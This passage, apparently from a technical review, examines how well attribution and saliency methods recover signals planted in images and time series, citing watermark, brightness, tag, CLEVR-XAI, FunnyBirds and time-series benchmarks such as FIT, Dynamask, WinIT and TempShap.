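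Real recordings are rarely so exact, but in a densely sampled heartbeat the neighbours of a sample nearly determine it, so the dependence that the criterion tests for becomes very small. The paper proposes replacing the map with a larger array with an entry for every combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. Each entry would still have to meet the same condition, so the array would have the same gap. A joint score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would avoid this gap, because the two values together determine the forecast.

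## Experiments with signals planted in images

Experiments with planted signals give some idea of how often attribution maps mislead about networks that people actually train. Mathematics can show only that the maps may mislead. In these experiments, the experimenter adds a feature to the images, such as a logo, so that it predicts the class. The experimenter then trains a network, confirms that it uses the feature, and checks whether the attribution maps mark it.

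Ordinary photographs don't allow this check. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) observes that an outline of the bird in a photograph is not the correct map for a bird classifier, because the network may also rely on the background. Its test images show geometric shapes, some very small, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.

A network may not use a signal planted in its training images. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that the "correct" attribution scores derived from a dataset may be wrong for an imperfect network trained on it, and recommends pairing such data with hand-built models.

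### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a translucent watermark, a Q-shaped logo with some text, in the upper part of photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the watermark, so it was informative about the class. In the second, half of each class carried it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

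They tested each network on all three versions to see whether it used the watermark. The scores below are the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image, so guessing would score 50.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
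| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut, since their score drops by 13 points when the watermark stops predicting the class. The networks in the second row score about the same in every condition.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area,

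$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i},$$

where $W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels, $D = 16{,}384$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $a_i$ is the average absolute score of pixel $i$ over its three colour values. An RIW of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the importance of an average pixel.

If the maps reflected what the networks had learned about the classes, the RIW should be much higher for networks that learned the shortcut than for those trained on the balanced version. The table gives the mean RIW for watermarked cat images, followed by the share of the variation in RIW that two factors explain. The means for watermarked dog images are slightly lower.

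| Method | RIW, informative in training | RIW, balanced in training | RIW, absent in training | Explained by a visible watermark | Explained by informative versus balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
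| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |

Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. Gradient SHAP is a sampling-based method related to Integrated Gradients. The edge filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbours and does not use the network.

A visible watermark therefore gets roughly twice the average importance whether or not it was informative in training. Without the watermark, the same area gets between 1.0 and 1.2 times the average. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend on visual salience, meaning the brightness or contrast of a structure in the raw image, and only negligibly on what the network learned. Because a map can mark an informative structure simply for being bright, they suggest that some well-known successes may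 be coincidences, including the use of LRP to discover a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

### How much of the result comes from the network

The network affects the scores in the table, contrary to the claim that it hardly matters. The edge filter's score is the same in every row of the experiment because the test images are the same, but LRP-αβ's score ranges from 1.77 to 3.18, and only the network changed. Across all three training settings, the setting explains between 8% and 31% of the variation, depending on the method.

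Networks that never saw a watermark in training may also respond to one. Their score falls from 89.8 on clean images to 87.1 when half of each class carries the watermark, and to 84.7 when it is mostly on dogs. If the unfamiliar watermark only added noise to the output, it should lower the score about equally in both cases. The larger drop when it is mostly on dogs suggests that it pushes the output towards "cat". The same pattern appears when the watermark's position varies (85.0 and 83.6). A faithful map of such a network should therefore mark the watermark.

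The balanced networks are a harder case for the maps because their performance barely changes with the watermark. But the RIW uses absolute values, so it cannot show whether scores cancel. Two watermark pixels with scores of 3 and $-3$ add nothing to the total, and two with scores of 3 and 3 add 6, but both pairs contribute 6 to the RIW. A network that has learned to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it would use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, and could have many scores of opposite sign there. Comparing signed sums would have been a better test of whether the maps differ between a network that uses the watermark as evidence and one that cancels it.

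The figure of 2% to 3% also understates the difference somewhat, because it pools images with and without watermarks. Adding the watermark to a cat image raises the RIW under LRP-αβ by 1.10 in the informative setting, about 40% more than the increase of 0.79 in the balanced one. For the other four methods, the increase is only 13% to 18% larger in the informative setting, so the problem remains.

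Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding inverted, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The retrained networks performed about as well as before. The pictures contained the same information, and the edge filter gave the same result. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark in all three settings. Integrated Gradients did so in two settings and showed no visible shift in the third. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

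The formulas explain most of this. At their default settings, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients all roughly scale a pixel's score by its distance from zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding, where zero is black, but close to it in the inverted encoding, where zero is white. For these methods, "salience" is therefore partly distance from an arbitrary zero, and contrast with the surroundings cannot account for the reversal.

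There is evidence that a better baseline helps. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, measured the share of a map's total score that fell on the object a network needed to use. Integrated Gradients had a share of 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as the baseline. They also found that applying the LRP-ε rule in every layer performed very poorly on images, while other LRP rules did well.

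Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings, partly because most users have no known answer to tune a method against. This makes their experiment a fair test of common practice but weaker evidence about attribution in general, especially as they tested only one small type of network for each task. They also did not measure how much importance the cat or dog itself received, and they acknowledge that it may have been as much as the watermark received. The study does show that a bright watermark on a map made with default settings is poor evidence that the network treats the watermark as a sign of the class.

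### Brightness as the planted signal

In a second study, Clark and colleagues varied overall brightness, which, unlike a watermark, is spread over the whole image. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class. In the baseline version, they gave every picture the same distribution of lightness.

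Networks trained on the informative version relied heavily on brightness, scoring 96.8 on similar images but 64.3 on the balanced ones. No small group of pixels could be the correct attribution, so the study measured the share of total importance assigned to lightness values rather than to hue and saturation.

For every method except Deconvolution, the share rose when the test image was brighter and fell when it was darker, regardless of what the network had learned. This pattern is wrong for a network that treats darkness as evidence of an animal and brightness as evidence of a vehicle, because either one should make lightness more important. With Deconvolution, the share rose slightly for both dark and bright images, and only for networks trained on the informative version, as it should with a faithful method.

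The zero baseline again accounts for much of the failure. The average lightness was about 1/3 in the darkened pictures and 2/3 in the brightened ones, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the input will give lightness scores about twice as large for the bright pictures, even if the gradient stays the same. Zero lightness is also a black picture, which for these networks is extreme evidence for "animal", so it cannot represent the absence of evidence. A medium grey would be a more sensible baseline, but the study did not test one.

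Even a perfect result on this test would be of limited use to someone looking at an attribution map. Displays usually combine the channels into one colour per pixel, so the viewer would see importance everywhere in the image but not how much of it belongs to lightness.

### Signals that the user does not expect

The watermark study measured importance in an area the experimenters had chosen, but someone checking a new network doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

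The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on these signals by adding the signal to images that a network had assigned to some other class. They then counted how often the network's answer switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. A network counted as relying on the signal if its answer switched more than 85% of the time. For a "normal" network, the switch rate had to stay below 10% for every class and every signal.

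For the tag, they compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The results for networks that used the tag and networks that did not were surprisingly close:

| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network uses tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
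|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, a normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than the maps of a network that depended on the tag did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, detected the tag best but also produced the most false alarms. These results support the salience account, and the networks were checked more directly than in the watermark study. The check is still coarse, since adding a tag could change a normal network's scores without changing its answer.

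The maps were no better at revealing an unknown tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag, to imitate a user who has no example of it. The maps had low similarity, between 0.32 and 0.42, for every method except guided backpropagation. But these differences wouldn't lead a user to the tag, because a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. Two networks may also give different maps for reasons unrelated to the tag.

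The blurred background was the hardest signal for attribution methods to reveal. None of them reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the experimenters knew what to look for. Blur is a property of many neighbouring pixels together, so this result fits the general difficulty these methods have with distributed signals.

The study also tested two alternatives to attribution. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept that the user defines by examples. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them by name, and it gave fewer false alarms. However, it missed the blur and could detect only signals on the list of concepts. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the network relied on a signal, more of the top-ranked images for a test image with that signal also contained it.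 This held for all three signals, including blur, but the user still had to choose a test image with the signal and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network. Those who were not warned about possible false cues did not clearly reject the defective network, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

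*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked 16 attribution tools on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. The researchers planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Some were small patches, others were ordinary objects in the scene, and the rest changed the style of the whole picture. The tools often failed to identify the trigger, even with images that contained it.

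### The same picture with a different question

Arras and colleagues provide a good test of whether an attribution map depends on more than salience. They used 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and a network that answers questions about them. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" a good map should mark the cyan sphere, and for a question about another object in the same scene it should mark that object. A map based on salience alone, such as the output of an edge filter, would be the same for every question about a scene.

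On nearly 40,000 questions about single objects, the best version of LRP placed an average of 85% of its total score on the object the question asked about. Integrated Gradients placed 71% there, the plain gradient 49%, and gradient times input 43%. Grad-CAM was among the worst methods. Many scenes contain several objects of similar brightness, so a method could hardly reach the higher percentages just by highlighting whatever stands out.

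These figures are somewhat too high, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same correct answers they used to score it. They also assumed that the network looks at the object each question is about. To check this, they repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object, and the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. Tuning may explain why a method scores 0.85 instead of 0.75, but it cannot make an edge filter's output depend on the question.

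Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used images of cartoon birds to test whether attribution maps change with the class being explained. For each image, they computed maps for two wrong classes, each of which shared a different pair of parts with the bird shown. Each map should shift towards the parts its class shares with the bird. Integrated Gradients maps did so in 91% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the network. Grad-CAM's rate ranged from 93% on one network to 48% on another, which is about what a random map would achieve.

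Salience is therefore a serious source of error in attribution maps, especially with default settings, but it doesn't fully explain them. Many maps reflect both what the network does and how the image looks, and users can't easily separate the two.

### Classes that depend on a combination

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is the source of the test images whose class depends on whether two shapes match in brightness, an exclusive-or (XOR) relation. The shapes are a T and an L, each made of four squares as in Tetris. Other versions of the task use only one shape, either at a fixed position or with varying position and rotation. The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise or photographs.

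The networks solved the XOR task almost perfectly, so they must have used both shapes. *XAI-TRIS* compared sixteen attribution methods by the share of importance they assigned to the shapes, and by how far the remaining importance would have to move to reach them. No method was best in every case, and a method's results could differ greatly between two equally accurate types of network. With smoothed-noise backgrounds, an edge filter outperformed nearly all the methods, both on the XOR task and on the task with moving shapes.

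The edge filter scores well because the planted signal is easy to see. A heavily smoothed background has few edges of its own, so almost any edge in the image belongs to a shape. Any attribution method that favours salient structures will score well for the same reason. *XAI-TRIS* warns that the moving shapes were unusually prominent. The smoothed background also contains suppressors, so a method can lose points for marking pixels that the network uses.

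PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to avoid suppressors, did best on the XOR task. They tend to reproduce the whole pattern that the network learned, and in this task both shapes always appear in the same places. They did worse when the shapes moved, so their success is limited evidence that they can explain combinations in general.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested attribution on a wider range of logical relations, and every method violated some of the expectations people normally have of a map. XOR was a typical difficulty. The paper argues that maps often work to some extent because XOR is rare in real images, where an object usually requires several things together (AND) in one of many possible forms (OR). This seems plausible for recognising dogs or lighthouses, but it is less reassuring for tasks that depend on whether two things match, such as judging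 the symmetry of a face or an organ.

*FunnyBirds* is closer to ordinary image classification. Each of its 50 species is a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and every part also occurs in other species. Hesse and colleagues measured the true importance of a part by removing it from the scene and recording the drop in the network's score. The training data included birds with missing parts, so these images were not out of distribution.

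Most methods identified the important parts of an image well but ranked them poorly by importance. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 for identifying them, but the rank correlation between its scores and the parts' true importance was only 0.18 to 0.34. The highest correlation across all 24 pairings of a method and a network was 0.58.

The measure of true importance may be part of the problem. It removes one part at a time, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge treats the parts as if the network processed them separately. Like occlusion, it therefore fails when either of two parts is enough. If a species is recognisable from its tail and beak, or from its tail and wings, both the beak and the wings count as unimportant. A map that marks them as important would lose points, though many people would consider it correct to do so.

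The highest overall score went to BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image almost independently and adds up the results. One score per location almost fully describes such a network. Hesse and colleagues say an attribution map may be too crude a summary of networks that combine distant parts of the image in more complicated ways.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reduced the same birds to white silhouettes on black, leaving 47 species that differ only in shape. On a measure of overlap with the true importance, where 1 is perfect, six methods averaged between 0.29 and 0.38. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of the picture, separated the bird from the background well (0.93 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance) but distributed importance wrongly among the bird's parts.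 For several methods the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so a method that did well on one silhouette could fail almost completely on another.

When the answer depends on a relation between objects, even the experimenters cannot say exactly which pixels a correct map should mark. Arras and colleagues also prepared 100,000 complex questions, which involve counting, comparing and spatial relations. One is about the objects the same size as a small brown sphere. The correct map could mark only the sphere, the sphere and the other small objects, or every object the network has to consider to reach the answer. They prepared a separate answer key for each of these readings. All three keys mark only objects, so none represents the relation "same size".

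## Experiments with signals planted in time series

Planted signals are even more useful for time series than for images, because nobody can judge by eye whether an attribution method has highlighted the right cells in a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps, where each cell is one variable at one time step. Experimenters usually fill the grid with noise, alter a known set of cells according to the class, and train a network to tell the classes apart.

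### Boxes in noise

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 datasets of this kind by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background. Every sample has 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In most layouts, they added 1 to each cell in a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The ordinary boxes cover more than 35% of the cells and the small ones less than 10%. In the "rare" layouts, the signal takes up less than 5% of the cells and lies in only a few variables or a few time steps.

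Ismail and colleagues studied two recurrent networks (LSTMs), a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters slide only along the time axis. They applied ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did, and no method clearly stood out. With LSTMs, replacing the highest-scored cells with fresh noise lowered accuracy in much the same way as replacing random cells.

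Two measures summarise the errors: precision, the share of high scores that fall on informative cells, and recall, the share of informative cells that get high scores. Low recall is weak evidence against a map here, because a network doesn't need every cell in the box. If the background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of any nine informative cells has the right sign 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary box contains more than 875 cells. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may ignore some informative cells.

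Low precision is harder to justify. In the autoregressive backgrounds, a cell just before or after the box shares noise with its neighbour inside, so a good network might use it as a suppressor. But Ismail and colleagues generated each variable independently, so an uninformative variable can neither carry evidence nor cancel noise. A map that marks nearly all 50 variables at an informative step is therefore wrong, unless the trained network responds to variables that an ideal network would ignore. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

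### Separating time from variables

To narrow down the cause, Ismail and colleagues treated the same grids as pictures and trained an ordinary image-style convolutional network on them. Its maps separated the informative cells from the rest, while the TCN's maps tended to highlight whole time steps. They also gave TCNs handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, arranged as time series in several ways. The maps were readable with one variable and 784 time steps, but harder to read with two variables and 392 steps, and with 28 variables and 28 steps.

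Ismail and colleagues conclude that attribution fails when the input has both a time axis and a variable axis. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because changing how the input is arranged also changes the network. The image-style network and the TCN may compute different functions, and if the TCN responds to irrelevant variables, its attribution map should be different. Ismail and colleagues don't recommend treating time series as images in general, because this often makes the model less accurate.

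Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map of the input.
2. For each time step, set all its variables to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the score of the time step.
3. At each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time, recompute the map, and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the score of the variable.
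4. Multiply the two scores to get the score of the cell.

The published pseudocode does not make clear whether step 3 masks the variable at one time step or throughout the series. On a 50 by 50 grid, the full procedure needs about 2,550 extra maps if no time steps are skipped. A variant that scores the time steps and the variables separately needs only 100.

The gains were moderate. The scores below are the areas under the precision and recall curves for TCNs. DeepSHAP approximates SHAP values by comparing each unit's activation with its activation at several baselines.

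| Method | Precision, fixed box | Recall, fixed box | Precision, moving box | Recall, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A precision of 0.38 is still low when more than a third of the cells are informative, although this precision is an area under a curve and is not directly comparable with that share. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, probably because SmoothGrad adds random noise each time it computes a map.

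The multiplication also suits the planted signal, which is a box, because a product of two scores can reproduce a box. If a network instead relies on variable 1 at step 1 and on variable 2 at step 2, the variant that needs less computation gives both steps and both variables a high score. The products are then high for all four cells, although only two of them matter.

### Methods built for time series

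Later methods change how they remove a cell or which prediction they look at. FIT, which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What went wrong and when?*, applies to models that update their prediction at every step, such as a hospital model that re-estimates a patient's risk each hour. It scores a variable by how much of the latest change in the prediction that variable can account for:

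$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the total change at time $t$, and the second is the part left unexplained when only the variables in $S$ are known. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in an hour, a divergence of 0.83. If the new heart rate alone brings the prediction to 0.7, the remaining divergence is 0.03 and heart rate scores 0.80. If the new blood pressure alone leaves the prediction at 0.2, blood pressure scores zero.

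When some variables are unknown, FIT makes a prediction by filling them in with samples from a generator, a second network that has learned which values are plausible given the past and the known variables. It can still miss the effect of a combination when it scores variables one at a time. If the risk rises only when heart rate and blood pressure change together, each can score zero alone. FIT can also score the pair jointly, but Tonekaboni and colleagues scored single variables when they compared it with other methods.

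FIT, an attribution method, was tested on a dataset called State, in which each time series switches between two hidden states. The label depends on one variable in the first state and on another in the second. FIT scored 0.80 at ranking the important cells (a cell is one variable at one time step) above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other method tested scored above 0.57. However, cells were labeled important in the answer key only at the moment the state changed.

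Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, reran the State experiment with a different key. Because one variable determines the label at each time step, they argued that the key should mark one cell per step as important. With this key, Integrated Gradients scored 0.91 instead of 0.57, second to their own method, Dynamask, which scored 0.93. Every other method, including FIT, scored 0.85 or less. Much of the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients on this task therefore came from the choice of key.

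Even the second key may not match what the network uses. The network receives the three variables but not the hidden state, so it has to infer the state to determine which variable matters. In the original version of State, the two variables that can determine the label each differ in average by 2 between the states, so both are useful for inferring the state. A map that marks both at the same step could therefore be faithful to the network and still receive a lower score.

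Dynamask learns a map for each prediction. It gives every cell a mask value between 0 and 1 and blends the cell with the average of the same variable at nearby times:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i} .$$

An optimiser then adjusts the mask so that the prediction stays the same while only a chosen fraction of the cells keep their original values. A penalty pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. Researchers can try different fractions to look for the smallest set of cells that preserves the prediction.

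Blending with nearby values removes spikes and sudden jumps, but it hardly affects a slow trend or a raised level. In the interior of a box from the 2020 benchmark, a cell's neighbours are raised to the same level, so their average still contains the signal. Dynamask can then mark these cells as unimportant even if the network depends on them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested Dynamask on a hand-written function. At certain time steps, the function returns the sum of the squares of certain variables, and at all other steps it returns zero. The test covered only 5 methods, and all of them, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, had a precision of at least 0.99. Attribution therefore doesn't fail just because the input is a grid of times and variables. The errors in the 2020 benchmark must be related to the trained networks, either because the networks respond to irrelevant variables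 or because the methods explain them badly.

Dynamask had a recall of 0.58 when few variables mattered, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the other methods. This gap overstates Dynamask's advantage because the answer key marks all relevant cells as equally important, which favors a nearly binary mask over scores that are correct in size. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each relevant cell a score of exactly $x^2$, which is its true contribution to the sum, so a cell with a value of 0.1 gets 0.01 and a cell with a value of 2 gets 4.

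### Delayed effects

FIT looks only at the change in the prediction at the time of the observation. WinIT, from Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, looks at a window of later predictions. Let $i_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a generator replaces a variable from time $a$ through time $b$. The importance of the variable at time $a$ for that prediction is

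$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b ,$$

and WinIT averages this over the window. For example, suppose a spike at step 10 changes the prediction at step 12. Replacing steps 10 to 12 removes the spike and replacing steps 11 and 12 doesn't, so step 10 gets a high score. Step 9 gets zero, because the spike disappears whether the replacement starts at step 9 or step 10.

Leung and colleagues tested this on series whose label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one variable, and on a version where the label changes two steps later. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline, and augmented occlusion replaces a cell with values drawn from the data.

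| Method | Immediate effect | Effect after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Dynamask | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| WinIT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FIT and augmented occlusion fail completely once there is a delay, while the gradient-based methods are unaffected. Integrated Gradients loses points because it also marks later spikes, which the answer key leaves out. But after a series has had two spikes, either one justifies a label of 1, so marking the second may be faithful. Dynamask's figure should also be read with caution, because its nearly binary scores produce many ties and the result can depend on how the curve is drawn. On State, Leung and colleagues measured 0.278 for Dynamask with one way of drawing the curve and 0.038 with another.

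WinIT's subtraction can give all the credit to one of two peaks when both matter. Suppose a model raises an alarm at step 14 if a variable peaks at both step 10 and step 14. Replacing step 14 alone cancels the alarm, and replacing everything from step 10 onwards has no further effect, so the second peak gets all the credit for that prediction. If either peak were enough, replacing step 14 alone would change nothing, and the first peak would get all the credit. WinIT's perfect score on single spikes may therefore not carry over to rhythms or sequences.

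### Which lag matters in a forecast

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for single input cells of a forecasting model. It sets absent cells to the average of the training data and divides the negative squared error of the forecast among the cells. A cell therefore gets a positive score if it makes the forecast more accurate, so computing the scores requires the true outcome.

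A window of 24 steps and 14 variables has $2^{336}$ combinations of cells, so TempShap samples them. It restores the cells one by one in a random order, records how much each reduces the error, and then repeats this in the reverse order. Averaging over many such pairs of orders gives an unbiased estimate.

The main test used 24 time steps and 8 variables. One variable affected the target only at steps 8 to 11 and another only at steps 16 to 19, so their average positions were 9.5 and 17.5. TempShap ranked these two variables highest and estimated their average positions at 9.7 and 17.0. Importance spread evenly over all 24 steps would have an average position of 11.5. If the misplaced importance is spread evenly over the window, both estimates imply that about 90% of each variable's importance was at the correct steps. In two further tests, Zhao and colleagues planted effects that weakened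 as the forecast reached further ahead, and the scores declined with them.

They also built a game small enough to compute Shapley values exactly, with 6 time steps, 2 variables and 4,096 combinations of cells. They planted the signal at steps 2 and 3, an average position of 2.5. The exact and estimated Shapley values both gave an average position of 2.54, and the rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.91.

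A third check used DLinear, a linear forecaster, on real data about weather, electrical transformers and exchange rates. When the forecast is the quantity being attributed, each cell's exact Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. TempShap reproduced these values exactly. This confirms that the code is correct but is weak evidence about how it performs on harder models, because restoring a cell in a linear model has the same effect regardless of the order in which cells are restored.

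In one respect, these tests are easier than attribution in practice. Zhao and colleagues drew the planted signals independently at each time step, so the information existed in only one place. In an autocorrelated series, neighbouring steps contain much of the same information, so the dispute over whether they should share the credit applies again. On the real datasets, most of the importance profiles were nearly flat over time.

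Zhao and colleagues tested redundancy between variables by giving a network two equally noisy copies of one signal. They compared each method's scores with the accuracy lost when both copies were removed. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the pair's scores from removing one copy at a time totalled only 50% of that loss, because the network could still use the other copy. TempShap's scores totalled 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the two results (84% and 72%) were too variable to tell apart.

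This is an advantage over occlusion, but it depends on whether each input is a single cell or a whole variable. When Zhao and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for whole variables, the same pair got 347% of its joint value. Removing the entire history of one copy produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and the network's errors on those inputs inflate the credit.

TempShap's advantage in removal tests is also fragile. It beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 comparisons when Zhao and colleagues replaced the removed cells with averages, but in only 11 when they used values predicted from the remaining cells.

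### Whether the 2020 failure persists

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, found the same problem using real data. They surrounded single-variable series, such as records of power demand, with random noise in extra variables and time steps. Three attribution methods detected the important time steps but, with TCNs and transformers, had trouble finding the one real variable.

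They then moved the real series to different positions within the noise. For power demand, Integrated Gradients' rankings of the real series' cells had an average correlation between positions of 0.85 in an LSTM, 0.06 in a TCN and 0.03 in a transformer. The LSTM's maps could still be wrong, because a method that always ranks the latest steps highest would also be consistent.

There is little evidence on newer models. In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2025) applied a simplified form of temporal saliency rescaling to five recent models, one of them built on a pretrained language model. This form measures changes in the model's output instead of changes in a saliency map. It did well in removal tests, where Dynamask came last on all three datasets. But these were real datasets without a planted signal, so the tests cannot show whether a method marks irrelevant variables as important.

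Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do have a known answer, but none repeats the 2020 design with current models:

- *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses artificial series with daily, weekly and annual cycles. Its correct scores come from applying SHAP to the formula that generated the data. The transformer's scores were close to these except for the month, whose importance they understated. It is unclear whether the explanation is wrong or the transformer simply learned too weak an annual cycle.
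- *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants drivers of the forecast in windows of 96 steps and 4 variables. Each variable also has a random level, a random scale and a cycle of 24 steps, so the background is more realistic than plain noise.
- Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned their bird silhouettes into time series by walking around the outline and recording the distance from the centre. They removed a wing or tail from the picture, recomputed the series, and took the change in the classifier's output as the true importance. Here the evidence is a shape, which is a welcome change. However, removing a wing can change the length of the outline and shift every later point, so the change in output may reflect more than the missing wing.

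Two studies of older networks give evidence of this failure, but TempShap shows that cell-level scores can find both the right variable and the right time in a small LSTM. No one has tested whether maps for current transformers and pretrained forecasters still mark every variable at an important step.

### What the designs leave out

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, lists eight studies from 2020 to 2025 that generated their own test series, and offers a software package to replace such one-off code. The package adds a pattern, such as a peak, trough or pulse, to a background within a limited window and records that window as the correct answer. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) constructs its series the same way and deliberately uses only patterns in one continuous window.

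Baer warns that a network may learn an accidental difference between the classes instead of the planted pattern. Standardising each series can create such a difference. If one class has a positive pulse and the other doesn't, shifting every series to an average of zero pushes the background of the first class below zero. A network can then recognise the class from cells outside the window, and a faithful map would get a poor score for highlighting them.

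A bigger limitation is that the correct answer in these designs is nearly always a set of cells. This suits methods that give one score per cell, particularly when the signal is a raised level or a spike, because each altered cell is unusual by itself. The signal can also be an oscillation within a window, as in one of Baer's examples, but a map that covers the window passes the test even if it doesn't show that the frequency mattered.

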